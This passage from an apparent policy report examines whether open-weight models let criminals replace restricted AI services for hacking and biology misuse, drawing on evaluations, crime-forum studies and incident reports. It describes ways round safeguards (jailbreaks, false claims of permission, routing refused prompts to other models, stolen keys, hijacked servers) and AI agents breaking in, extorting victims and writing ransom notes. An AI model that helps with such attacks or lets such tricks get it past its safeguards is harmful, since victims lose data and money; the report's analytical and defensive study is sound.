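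Removing the model's refusals does not restore the missing skill, but the 9.5-point reduction is small, and general programming ability seems to supply most of what a hacker needs. An actor could also use another model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test. Moonshot justified the release partly by saying that closed models available for at least three months were still better. Maier objects that outsiders cannot check a comparison made on an internal test. Tests on UK AISI's ranges have since provided a partial check, and K3.1 Pro performed level with a closed model from June.

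### Biology and chemistry

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made the most thorough attempt to find out how dangerous an open model could become in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers played the part of an attacker. They rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it refused almost none, then trained it further on biology problems with access to a web browser. They assumed the attacker had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, a team able to run this kind of training, and the knowledge to assemble the biology data. They thought a novice would probably lack that knowledge.

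Even so, the altered gpt-oss was no better overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI did not consider highly dangerous. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, scored lower on the other three, and did about as well in tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. It answered written questions well but could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's early training by about half, but the researchers saw no clear effect when they compared it with a similar model trained without those cuts. That is even less than Moonshot achieved with its cuts.

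All the models in that study are now well out of date, and newer evidence is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than US models and in more detail, but it did not check whether the answers were right. These results suggest that open and closed models differ less in their knowledge of biology than in how much of it they will share with unvetted users.

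*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares a new model, Beam, with an existing open model. It finds, across a range of tests including a trial with human participants, that Beam does not materially increase what people could already do in biological weapons work with the open model. For chemistry, it relies on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical threats and acknowledges that a high score would not show an ability to make a weapon.

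The Beam assessment, OpenAI's study and Moonshot's defence of K3.1 Pro all compare a new model with those already available. This is a sensible way to judge one release, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally good one. However, the baseline rises with every release. Each developer can be right that its own model adds almost nothing, even though open models become far more capable from one year to the next.

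### What different tasks require

A lag of several months makes no difference to a fraudster who only needs convincing scam messages, but it matters a lot to someone trying to break into a well-defended network. The table sorts the main kinds of misuse by what they require. The last column is a judgement, because few tests examine a person and a model working together.

| Task | What the model must do | Open models by December 2026 | Who can manage with one |
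|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | Write fluent, plausible text | A small model on a home computer is enough | Anyone |
| Attacks using known flaws and public exploits | Find exposed machines, adapt existing code, keep going for many steps | The largest succeed against weakly or moderately defended test networks, in a minority of attempts | Professionals and criminal groups easily; opportunists with luck, through a hosted copy |
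| New exploits | Turn a flaw into a working attack | GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro can often do it, given the flaw; browsers remain difficult | People who can finish and check partial work |
| Networks with no known weakness | Discover a way in, then carry out the attack | K3.1 Pro failed; GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, succeeded | State-backed groups and top professionals, who must do much of the work themselves |
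| Biological or chemical weapons | Answer specialist questions and diagnose failed experiments | Knowledge close to that of closed models; practical help little tested | Trained scientists, for answers they can check |

The second row covers a great deal of everyday crime. For example, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) recounts an OALABS Research investigation of a man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions, and they looked for exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected the data. He was careless, and even edited his CV on a server he had hacked. The two AI services flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got round those by saying more firmly that he had permission.

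Uren believes the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a local machine. The tests support a weaker claim, that a large open model could probably have replaced the closed ones, since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's ranges. But GLM-5.2 needs a server that rents for about $24 an hour, and V4-Pro, also a leading open model, fell short of Sonnet 4.5. Uren cites no test that shows a model small enough for a home computer matching Opus 4.5. Someone with his habits would more likely have used a large open model through a hosting company, which could have monitored him.

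### Skill in place of a stronger model

What a person can achieve with AI depends on both their own skill and the model's, and one can partly make up for the other. This follows from the way weaker models fail. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved difficult self-contained problems but completed none of the multi-stage attacks. It often surveyed the target and completed an early break-in, but then failed to build on that progress in the remaining steps. Irregular concludes that the model lagged in sustained execution, not in the sophistication of its techniques.

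An experienced hacker can make up for a weaker model's gaps by dividing the attack into self-contained problems, giving the model one at a time, noticing wrong answers, and doing any step the model can't. A beginner whose model stalls at step 11 doesn't know what to do next, and so needs the strongest model available, one that can finish the whole job alone. But the strongest open models are also the largest, and beginners are the least able to host them.

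The testers ran these models without human help, so the results are closer to a novice's than to an expert's. Evidence for the expert's advantage is mostly indirect. Z.AI had university researchers and several leading Chinese security companies work with GLM-5.3, and they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews. It is unclear how many they would have found without the model. Uren also mentions established researchers who find bugs with open models weaker than the best closed ones. Trials with human participants test the expert's advantage more directly.

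An expert's skill can only partly make up for a weaker model, though. It helps most when the expert could have done the task anyway and uses the model to save time. If the task is at the limit of the expert's ability, a weaker model leaves the hardest part undone. K3 could help a specialist reproduce a crash in Chrome, but in 41 tries it never produced the full exploit, which is the part a specialist would most like to hand over. State-backed groups often want this kind of work, so they may have the most to gain from a stronger model even though they are the best able to use a weak one.

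Novices need less skill as open models learn to finish tasks alone. In July the best open model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. By December another got through a network with antivirus protection in three of ten. Once a model can do a job from start to finish, the user only has to ask for it and pay for several tries. Novices also don't have to host K3.1 Pro themselves, because testers met no refusals when they used it through the programming interface. This removes much of the novice's disadvantage for now, though hosting companies could restore it by adding filters or closing accounts.

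A hacker finds out within minutes whether an exploit works, but a novice growing a pathogen may wait days for a result and then not know what went wrong. The altered gpt-oss was worse than human experts at diagnosing such failures. A trained microbiologist can manage with a model that is sometimes wrong, because they will recognise many of its mistakes.

### Whether open models make restrictions on Mythos moot

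Uren argued in June 2026 that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". In Uren's view, open models were already close enough to the best closed ones that governments should stop worrying about guardrails and export bans and concentrate on securing their networks. Uren also argued that routine hacking no longer needed a frontier model and that experts were already working faster with open models.

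Uren was right about routine hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported at about the same time that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 as good as leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and in June no open model came close to it at that. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Uren conceded that attackers could not simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign.

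By the end of the year, the claim had come true for the models it was about. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after four months, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the ranges after four and a half. The future Uren describes, where everyone has such a model on their desk, is still some way off because K3.1 Pro needs at least 20 data-centre cards, but anyone can use it through a hosting company.

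Restricting a model therefore delays the spread of its abilities by several months. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the software's makers fixed a vulnerability in time and users installed the fix, attackers can't use GLM-5.3 to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* discusses sceptics who doubt that there was much danger to delay, since GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what happens when a model of that strength is available without them.

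The delay also affects beginners more than experts. An expert who could manage with GLM-5.2 lost little in the months before GLM-5.3 arrived, except on the hardest exploits. A beginner who needed a model to do everything had to wait for one that could and find a host that would not refuse. By then, the beginner could attack only what defenders had not yet fixed.

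## What crime forums show about low-skill offenders

Tests on simulated networks show what a beginner could do with an open model, but not whether beginners use one or what goes wrong when they try. Underground forums provide some evidence, because people there trade stolen accounts, sell tools, ask for help and complain. Two academic studies of forum discussions about AI both found plenty of curiosity, few signs that AI had turned novices into capable hackers, and a low opinion of models that users run themselves.

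### The CrimeBB study

Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde carried out the larger study, which came out in March 2026 and which they later extended to July. They searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark-web forums, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Their search terms included "LLM", "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having an AI write a program from plain-language instructions. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

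A topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, sorted these threads into 122 topics. The researchers identified 11 topics about AI and never counted more than 100 threads a month in them. Fewer than 25 threads at any time discussed WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot. The topic counts are certainly too low, because the model failed to place 43.7% of the threads from six boards devoted to AI.

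Most of the findings come from two researchers reading forum threads. They read 3,203, including a random sample of 300 and another 300 spread across the topics. The team ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on its own hardware for four days to select the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. About 80% of the selected threads were relevant, but the model nearly always put them in the wrong category. Its selections also made AI coding look much more common than it was in the random sample. One of the researchers read another 20,000 discussions, which makes it less likely that the model's selections distorted the results.

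### What novices got from AI

Sellers advertise criminal chatbots as free of restrictions and trained for crime. These chatbots attracted many requests for free access and long threads of speculation, but the researchers found no significant evidence that novices had succeeded in using them to learn hacking or build working tools. Users complained that the chatbots could not produce usable code without an expert's guidance. The apparent developers of one product admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better.

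Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes a similar case, in which leaked source code showed that a "hacker AI" was an ordinary open Mistral model that paraphrased public security articles, and that the advertised virus generator did not exist. Only about 200 of its at least 4,000 registered users had paid. Customers of both services had switched to an open-weight model, probably without knowing it, and got little for their money.

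Novices also had little need for new code. The forums are full of ready-made scripts, which their makers sell while the scripts work well and often give away once they become less effective. A beginner who can copy a proven script gains little from a chatbot's untested one, especially if they can't fix it. People who could already program did benefit, because they could divide a job into steps and spot mistakes, but they mostly described saving time in their day jobs or on harmless hobby projects.

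In one thread from early 2025, a user explained how to have DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, rewrite a free program that hides malware from antivirus tools. Another member scoffed that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour. That reply doesn't prove the method failed, but the researchers found no credible account in their sample of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better.

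AI was more useful for schemes that need large amounts of text and pictures. Forum members used it to fill websites that earn advertising money, write e-books, and chat with romance scam victims. Many of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still needed a lot of manual editing. Much of this work looks too innocent for a restricted service to refuse, so limits on the strongest models do little to stop it.

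### What people try after a refusal

The CrimeBB study's evidence on substitution comes mainly from forum discussions of jailbreaks. Users had some early success jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Discussion then turned to offline open models, where a jailbreak that works once keeps working. However, users found these models much weaker and slower than commercial ones, and running them took a lot of hardware.

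The researchers conclude that safeguards meaningfully hinder novices, even though they can't stop a determined attacker. They acknowledge that this may be a surprising result for a paper so critical of the AI industry. The trade in jailbreaks for offline models is also surprising, since a copy with its safeguards removed doesn't need a jailbreak. Some users may not have known such copies existed, or may have found that they worked badly.

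*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) reports similar results for a more skilled group. The researchers worked with Flare Systems, a company that collects forum posts, and looked for talk about malicious uses of AI between January and July 2025. Flare's search tool returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163 relevant conversations from 21 forums. Of these, 73 came from XSS and Exploit.in, elite forums that restrict who can join. They rated 32% of the conversations as technically advanced and 40% as basic.

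These forum members liked open models because the models refused less and nobody could monitor a copy on the user's own machine. Cost seemed to matter less. Many still thought local models were too weak for serious work. One XSS member told people who recommended them, "You'll never get even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of a commercial model. Another forum user asked how long it would take to train a malware-writing model on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card, and was told it would take months or years. The user seems to have misunderstood the options, since they could have downloaded a finished model and run it on that card the same day.

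The two studies describe the following ways round a refusal:

| Option | Attraction | Complaints and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak a mainstream service | Access to the strongest models | Methods soon stop working; members found Claude especially resistant |
| Buy a resold or stolen account | A seller offered a $250-a-month Google subscription for $80 | Usage limits, bans and, by 2026, many fake sellers; the safeguards still apply |
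| Pay for a criminal chatbot | No set-up and a promise of no refusals | Often weak or fraudulent; the seller may record everything |
| Use DeepSeek | A reputation for refusing less than American models | Members still traded prompts to get past its refusals |
| Run an open model offline | Privacy, and jailbreaks that keep working | Slow, weaker and demanding of hardware |

DeepSeek was the second most discussed legal AI tool in the Montreal data. It came up in 17 of the 61 conversations about such tools, compared with 32 for ChatGPT, 12 for Claude and 6 for Llama, another open-weight family. A mention of DeepSeek could refer to its open models or to the chatbot it runs, so these counts don't show whether people were switching to open models. One member recommended running it offline, but others may only have used the website.

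Experienced forum users assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic helped the police, and one advised others to approach every new chat as if they had been summoned to a police station. They also suspected that criminal chatbots might be traps or might steal their data. Self-hosting a model would have solved both problems, yet jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the material that Dupont and colleagues coded by theme, and worries about security only 3.2%. Most of these users apparently cared more about getting a good model than about keeping their use of it private.

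Unskilled offenders could also sometimes find paid help. One person offered $120 an hour for advice on AI that would answer illegal questions and for help setting it up, and two others offered their services. Installing a small model might take four hours, which would cost about $480 at that rate, within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker. The buyer would still need a suitable graphics card and would get only a small model.

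Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, similarly said in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models took considerable expertise and computing power. This is one analyst's impression, and the article gives no figures for it. It also argues that the barriers to criminal use of AI were starting to fall, partly because open models were catching up.

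Walton's explanation applies only to self-hosting, so hackers must have other reasons for not using hosted open models more. They may know Claude and ChatGPT better or get better results from them, and cheap resold accounts make it easy to keep using them. Hosted open models also lack the privacy that forum members liked.

### Whether the pattern held in 2026

The extension of the CrimeBB study is the best available test of whether the study's findings still hold. By 10 July 2026 the sample had grown to 175,290 threads. It gained about 77,000 threads in seven months, compared with 98,000 in the previous three years, although changes in how the archive gathers posts could account for some of the increase. The researchers read 575 threads for the extension.

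From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude, mostly for ordinary programming connected with illegal businesses. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, including one in which a weaker model began an answer and Claude continued it. Scammers sold access to Claude that they did not have. Other members finished programs with AI's help but could not make money from them.

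During months when open models were improving quickly, the most visible shift on the forums was towards a closed model, Claude. Someone who wants a web shop for stolen goods can ask for a web shop without mentioning the goods. No service has an obvious reason to refuse that request, so the person doesn't need a substitute. The shift to Claude is therefore weak evidence of what people do when they want help that Claude won't give.

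Security companies' reviews of the forums give more weight to open models. ReliaQuest found in 2026 that most offenders manipulated or jailbroke mainstream models, or moved to uncensored open-weight ones, rather than building their own AI systems. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026*, which examined more than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram channels, lists uncensored models among the main topics of interest. Neither result shows that novices did better with these models than they had before.

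Flashpoint, which sells intelligence about online criminal communities, says that in the first half of 2026 packaged tools made offenders able to run jailbroken or specially trained models on their own machines, so they no longer needed to buy access or ask for help on public forums. If that is right, offenders who successfully replaced restricted services would post less, and a study of forum posts would miss them.

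The CrimeBB researchers expect that people who had found a method that worked would sell it, adapt it or boast about it, as forum members have done with earlier tools, and they saw no such market. But elsewhere in the study they treat a decline in talk as a sign of success. Talk about AI-written web articles peaked early and then declined steadily, which they take as a sign that people had learned to produce them well, whereas they take the decline in talk about criminal chatbots since early 2024 as a sign of disappointment. The complaints in the chatbot threads support that reading, but the falling numbers alone fit either explanation.

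Even the extended data end within weeks of GLM-5.2's release and before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Complaints from 2024 and 2025 about weak offline models refer to models that newer ones have since overtaken. The complaint about hardware still applies to the largest models.

### What forum posts can and can't settle

Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB, so the study misses closed criminal groups and provides almost no evidence about states. The Montreal study includes vetted forums, but it covers only members who discuss their work with strangers. It notes that some of those members are undercover analysts. Skilled offenders may also keep their best methods to themselves. These gaps matter less for low-skill opportunists, who come to forums because they need help, though some may have moved to Discord and Telegram.

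A bigger problem for judging substitution is that the CrimeBB researchers tracked mentions of ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity over time, but not DeepSeek, Llama or Qwen. Their account of the move to offline models therefore rests on their reading of the threads, and it cannot show how many people tried to switch or how many gave up. Their search terms were also in English, so the results are less informative about Russian-speaking forums.

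It is also hard to tell how much of the novices' failure was due to safeguards. The study attributes it both to safeguards and to novices' inability to make good use of AI-written code. If that inability accounts for most of the failure, an unrestricted model would not have helped them much. The forum evidence can't separate the two causes, because for most of this period novices had to choose between a strong model that often refused and a weaker one that did not. DeepSeek R1 came closest to combining strength with few refusals, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since combined them more fully.

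The CrimeBB researchers suggest tracking the prices of faked nude pictures to measure how well safeguards on image generators work. In 2023 a forum member was selling such pictures of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. The researchers infer that safeguards were keeping some people from making the pictures themselves, since otherwise there would be little market for them. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont proposed measuring the share of criminal products that sellers advertise as powered by AI, but conceded that such advertising doesn't prove adoption. Sophos collected such advertisements in 2026 but did not verify their claims, and the fake virus generator shows that such claims can be false. Prices are harder to fake, and if novices come to see open models as a good substitute, they should pay less for jailbreaks and resold Claude accounts.

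## What incident reports show about skilled criminals and their suppliers

Incident reports show what some offenders did with AI, rather than what they say about it on forums. A security firm or an AI company caught these offenders and recovered their prompts, settings or scripts. The clearest case of a criminal replacing a restricted service with an open-weight model comes from a July 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

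### The hacker in Zhuhai

The report concerns a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, a self-described security researcher who attacks whatever is vulnerable. The hacker is a lone professional in the terms used here. They ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model operate a computer, and sent it orders over the messaging app Telegram. They had also set up Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, through a relay that made the requests harder to trace. A fourth tool gave them access to the Chinese models Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax.

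The campaign barely used Claude, whose history held ten entries, nearly all connection tests and checks on which model was running. The Codex logs were missing, but OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After further attempts, OpenAI disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign.

Unit 42 infers that controls of this kind "likely" led the hacker to pick the most permissive model. That is plausible, but the hacker had other reasons to prefer DeepSeek. Anthropic does not allow people in China to use Claude, so the hacker needed a relay to reach it but not to reach DeepSeek. The hacker was also used to DeepSeek, having already built a tool that used it to sort reports of new software flaws. DeepSeek may have refused some requests too, since the hacker's set-up included a ready-made jailbreaking add-on.

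The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, where DeepSeek could see every request. The hacker had hidden from Anthropic and OpenAI but apparently saw no need to hide from DeepSeek. The case therefore shows a professional moving from a strict service to a lenient one rather than to self-hosting.

DeepSeek did not break into any systems by itself. In the one autonomous session that Unit 42 recovered, from 7 May 2026, it chose a recently published flaw, found 84 machines with the affected software, and stopped when the settings on the only vulnerable one blocked the attack. It then compared ten product families, chose a more widespread one, and checked about 40 machines. Three ran vulnerable versions, but DeepSeek could not get into those either. Working manually, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42's total of more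 than 460 targets includes both autonomous and manual attempts.

Unit 42 thinks the attack only narrowly failed, because it would have succeeded against machines with weaker settings. It also says the model did hundreds of hours of targeting work in a few minutes. That estimate seems high, since a professional with an ordinary scanning script can also check 40 machines quickly. Still, the session took place before GLM-5.2 and its stronger successors came out, and the same hacker could switch to one of them by changing a setting.

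### JadePuffer

A ransomware case from the same summer attracted more attention but provides less evidence about substitution. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first extortion attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. An AI agent got into an exposed server, collected passwords, moved on to a production database and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. It sent more than 600 scripts, many with comments explaining the purpose of each step. When one login failed, it had a working fix 31 seconds later.

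The attack was less autonomous than that description implies. Clark clarified that a human chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the first credentials, as ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports. Expel's Aaron Walton, quoted in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), thinks this person behaved like an amateur. Nobody had saved the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a stock example from programming manuals but also a live wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the model had made it up or the operator owned it.

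Clark's account also suggests that the first server, through which the agent entered, was a decoy. It mentions "planted" text that the agent read and acted on, and a "jail" in which Sysdig captured files.

Sysdig could not see which model the agent used. It may have been Claude on a stolen key, DeepSeek through its own service, or a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a rented server. JadePuffer is therefore evidence that someone with little apparent skill can do real damage with a capable model. It does not show that an open model was good enough or that a restricted service would have stopped them.

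Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator returned within weeks, with the same contact address and a purpose-built program that encrypts about 180 types of file, including AI model weights. The program locks its key in a way that lets the operator recover it, which corrects the worst mistake of the first attack. It is unclear whether the operator, a model or a supplier wrote the program. The operator also returned to the same server, so if that server was a decoy, the new program may not have harmed anyone.

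### Extortion through Claude

Other extortionists did not need a substitute, because the restricted service did what they wanted. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one user who may have used Claude Code to attack at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped with the break-ins and sorted the stolen data. It then used the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes.

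The user got this help by supplying a file of standing instructions, in which they claimed to be testing security under contract. The file also listed their preferred methods of attack, so they were probably already skilled. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a filter for this type of activity, but the user had already stolen the data.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, shows that other criminals still used Claude a year later. Some were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. When affiliates found a victim's Claude keys (codes that let a program use a paid account), they switched to using those keys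 for their own attacks, and one stolen key worked for about three weeks.

A Russian-speaking extortionist in the same report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed. Someone satisfied with the open models of the time is unlikely to have gone to so much trouble.

But the criminals in these cyber cases used Anthropic's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Open models have since caught up with some of the weaker ones. GLM-5.2, for example, matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. An affiliate who lost access to Opus today would therefore lose much less by switching to an open model than one who lost access in early 2026.

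Few of these extortion cases tie a named model to the crime. Anthropic can name Claude because it runs Claude, but Sysdig could not name JadePuffer's model. PromptLocker, a program that looked like AI-driven ransomware, was a research prototype, not a crime. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reports that researchers at New York University built it, and that a complete attack used about $0.70 worth of a commercial model. Linking a named model to scam centres, where organised gangs run romance and investment frauds, is even harder, because investigators cannot tell from a fluent message which model wrote it.

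### How the cases came to light

Unit 42 learned of the Zhuhai campaign by luck, when the hacker's agent, while following an order, started a file server in the wrong directory and exposed the hacker's settings, target lists and logs to the internet. The hacker had otherwise been fairly careful, emptying the folders of attack code after use. A hacker with the same tools whose agent didn't make this mistake would not appear in any report.

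AI companies have a different blind spot, since each sees only its own users. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned from its own service for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic notes that it had banned more accounts than this and kept those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. So people who asked for little, or whom Anthropic stopped early, are probably under-represented. For most of these people, the bans also don't show whether they gave up, opened a new account or moved to an open model.

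A criminal who runs a model stripped of its safeguards on a rented server leaves no logs with an AI company, and a careful one leaves no public logs either. One would therefore expect few reported cases whether self-hosting is rare or fairly common among competent people. The companies that publish these reports also have their own interests. Palo Alto Networks and Sysdig sell protection against such attacks, and Anthropic benefits from showing that its monitoring works.

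### The trade in access to AI

An offender who can't set up a model may be able to pay someone who can. The security company Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that hardly any sellers have built their own model. Most resell an existing one, such as a jailbroken commercial model or a fine-tuned open-weight model, with a subscription and a support channel on Telegram. Free tools and stolen accounts dominate the cheap end of the market. At the expensive end, some sellers claim to host their own models so they depend less on mainstream providers.

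Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) documents several of these offers from the first half of 2026. MessiahGPT is advertised as answering anything and includes 50 free queries without registration. APEX AI is a kit that buyers install on their own machines, and its seller claims it can produce a complete attack plan from the name of a company's website. Trellix could not verify either product's claims. A likely successor to APEX AI, called APEX-AI, runs online for a monthly fee. Another dealer buys stolen Claude login sessions in bulk and pays more for accounts with more unused allowance.

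| What is for sale | Reported price | What the buyer must supply | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a criminal chatbot | $8 a month for MessiahGPT, $100 for APEX-AI | Cryptocurrency for MessiahGPT; no hardware | The seller, the police, or the provider if a commercial model is behind it |
| Stolen Claude session | $0.50 to $35, which is what the dealer pays thieves | A browser | Anthropic or the account's owner |
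| Relay to commercial models | 65% below official rates at a service called CheapAI | Ordinary software that can use the relay | The providers, if they detect it |
| Self-hosted kit | Not given for APEX AI; professional systems can cost thousands of dollars | Hardware and the skill to run the kit | Nobody |

Only the kit gives a buyer the full independence of an open model, but it also requires the most from the buyer. CheapAI and the stolen sessions leave the commercial model's safeguards in place, so they are of little help to a criminal whose requests the model refuses.

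### One seller and many buyers

This trade weakens the claim that restrictions shut novices out, because one competent person can set up a model and rent it to hundreds of people, much as contractors supply tools to state-linked hackers. Novices' access then depends on whether they can find an honest seller with a good product.

The best example of such a service in Anthropic's 2026 report is a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It disguised where their requests came from. Its developer noticed that Claude's filters annoyed the customers, so the platform began using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A later test of the software failed if any sensitive biology prompt reached Claude. The researchers did not have to find another model or learn to use one, because the platform switched for them.

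Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator's customers were working scientists, and Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. It also does not name the replacement models, which may have been closed models with looser rules. But the same software could just as easily send the refused requests to an open model with its safeguards removed.

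Criminal sellers are limited by what their customers will pay. Renting a server for the compressed GLM-5.2 costs about $17,200 a month, so a seller who charges $8 needs 2,150 customers to cover the rent, and one who charges $100 needs 172. The fake "hacker AI" that Kommersant wrote about had only about 200 customers. An $8 service is therefore likely to run a small model, pass its customers' questions to someone else's model, or use computing power that it doesn't pay for. MessiahGPT's claim to have trained its own large model from scratch is hard to believe at that price.

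### Hijacked AI servers

Criminals can easily find computing power to steal. Many people and companies host open models with a program called Ollama, which requires no password unless its owner adds one. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 such servers that anyone on the internet can reach. In June 2026, Sysdig watched someone in India use one of them to run a hacking tool that looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and tried to break in.

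The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four were open, including a stripped version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The tool was evidently written to work with any of them. A professional with this kind of software can replace a restricted service just by changing the address it sends requests to, provided the new model is good enough. However, all the targets Sysdig saw were practice systems, and Clark allows that the tool may have had a legitimate purpose, even though the computing power was stolen.

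*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that Symantec, another security company, set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Operators with plainly criminal aims sent the decoy their agent's entire instructions, which were to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, but most were searches for models and configuration files or attempts to use stolen keys.

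The operators had added a long jailbreak because their agent also looked for company systems that give access to paid commercial models, and they were ready to use any model they found, open or closed. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes a similar attempt in March 2026, when someone connected an exposed Ollama server to HexStrike AI, a free collection of more than 150 hacking tools.

Hijacking removes two of the obstacles to running an open model, since the victim pays for the hardware and the traffic leads back to the victim. It does less to get the thief a better model. Apart from the stripped Llama, the open models named in the Sysdig case had between four and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. A server that holds something like GLM-5.2 would be much more useful, but the owner of such expensive hardware has good reason to notice a stranger using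 it. Hijacking also takes skill, because the thief has to write or adapt software that finds the servers and keeps working when they go offline. Professionals are therefore likely to benefit first, including sellers who want to offer cheap access to others.

### Fraud among thieves

Many sellers cheat their customers, which is the best reply to the worry about them. Rapid7 finds that many services are short-lived or deceptive and that the smaller brands are often simple interfaces to public models. The creator of the original WormGPT shut it down in August 2023. Later products under that name share none of its code, and many pass questions to commercial models such as Grok or to the open-weight Mixtral. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly gave customers a different model and installed a program that stole their passwords.

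Beginners are the easiest customers to cheat because they can't tell good attack code from bad, so they can't judge a chatbot before they pay for it. Forum users' low opinion of these chatbots suggests that many beginners regret buying them. Even an honest product may disappoint them. According to its advertisement, APEX-AI will work "for you, not instead of you", and serious projects require skill with AI.

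This evidence shows that the market serves novices badly now, but it doesn't show that the market can't serve them. Free tools already make up for some of the missing skill. Anthropic reports that two of the groups it caught used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the planning and automation that hackers once had to build. As open models need less guidance, sellers will be able to offer novices a useful service just by hosting one honestly.

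A seller can also use AI to make a finished product without offering the model itself. Trellix followed one such seller on the forum Exploit, who disguises malicious programs from antivirus software and advertises AI as part of the method. Customers send in a program and get back a disguised version. Over five weeks the seller released updates, received a public review, argued with a customer about support and turned away files that the service couldn't disguise. A beginner can check such a product fairly easily, unlike a chatbot's advice, by seeing whether antivirus software catches it. Anthropic's 2025 report also includes a seller of AI-written ransomware.

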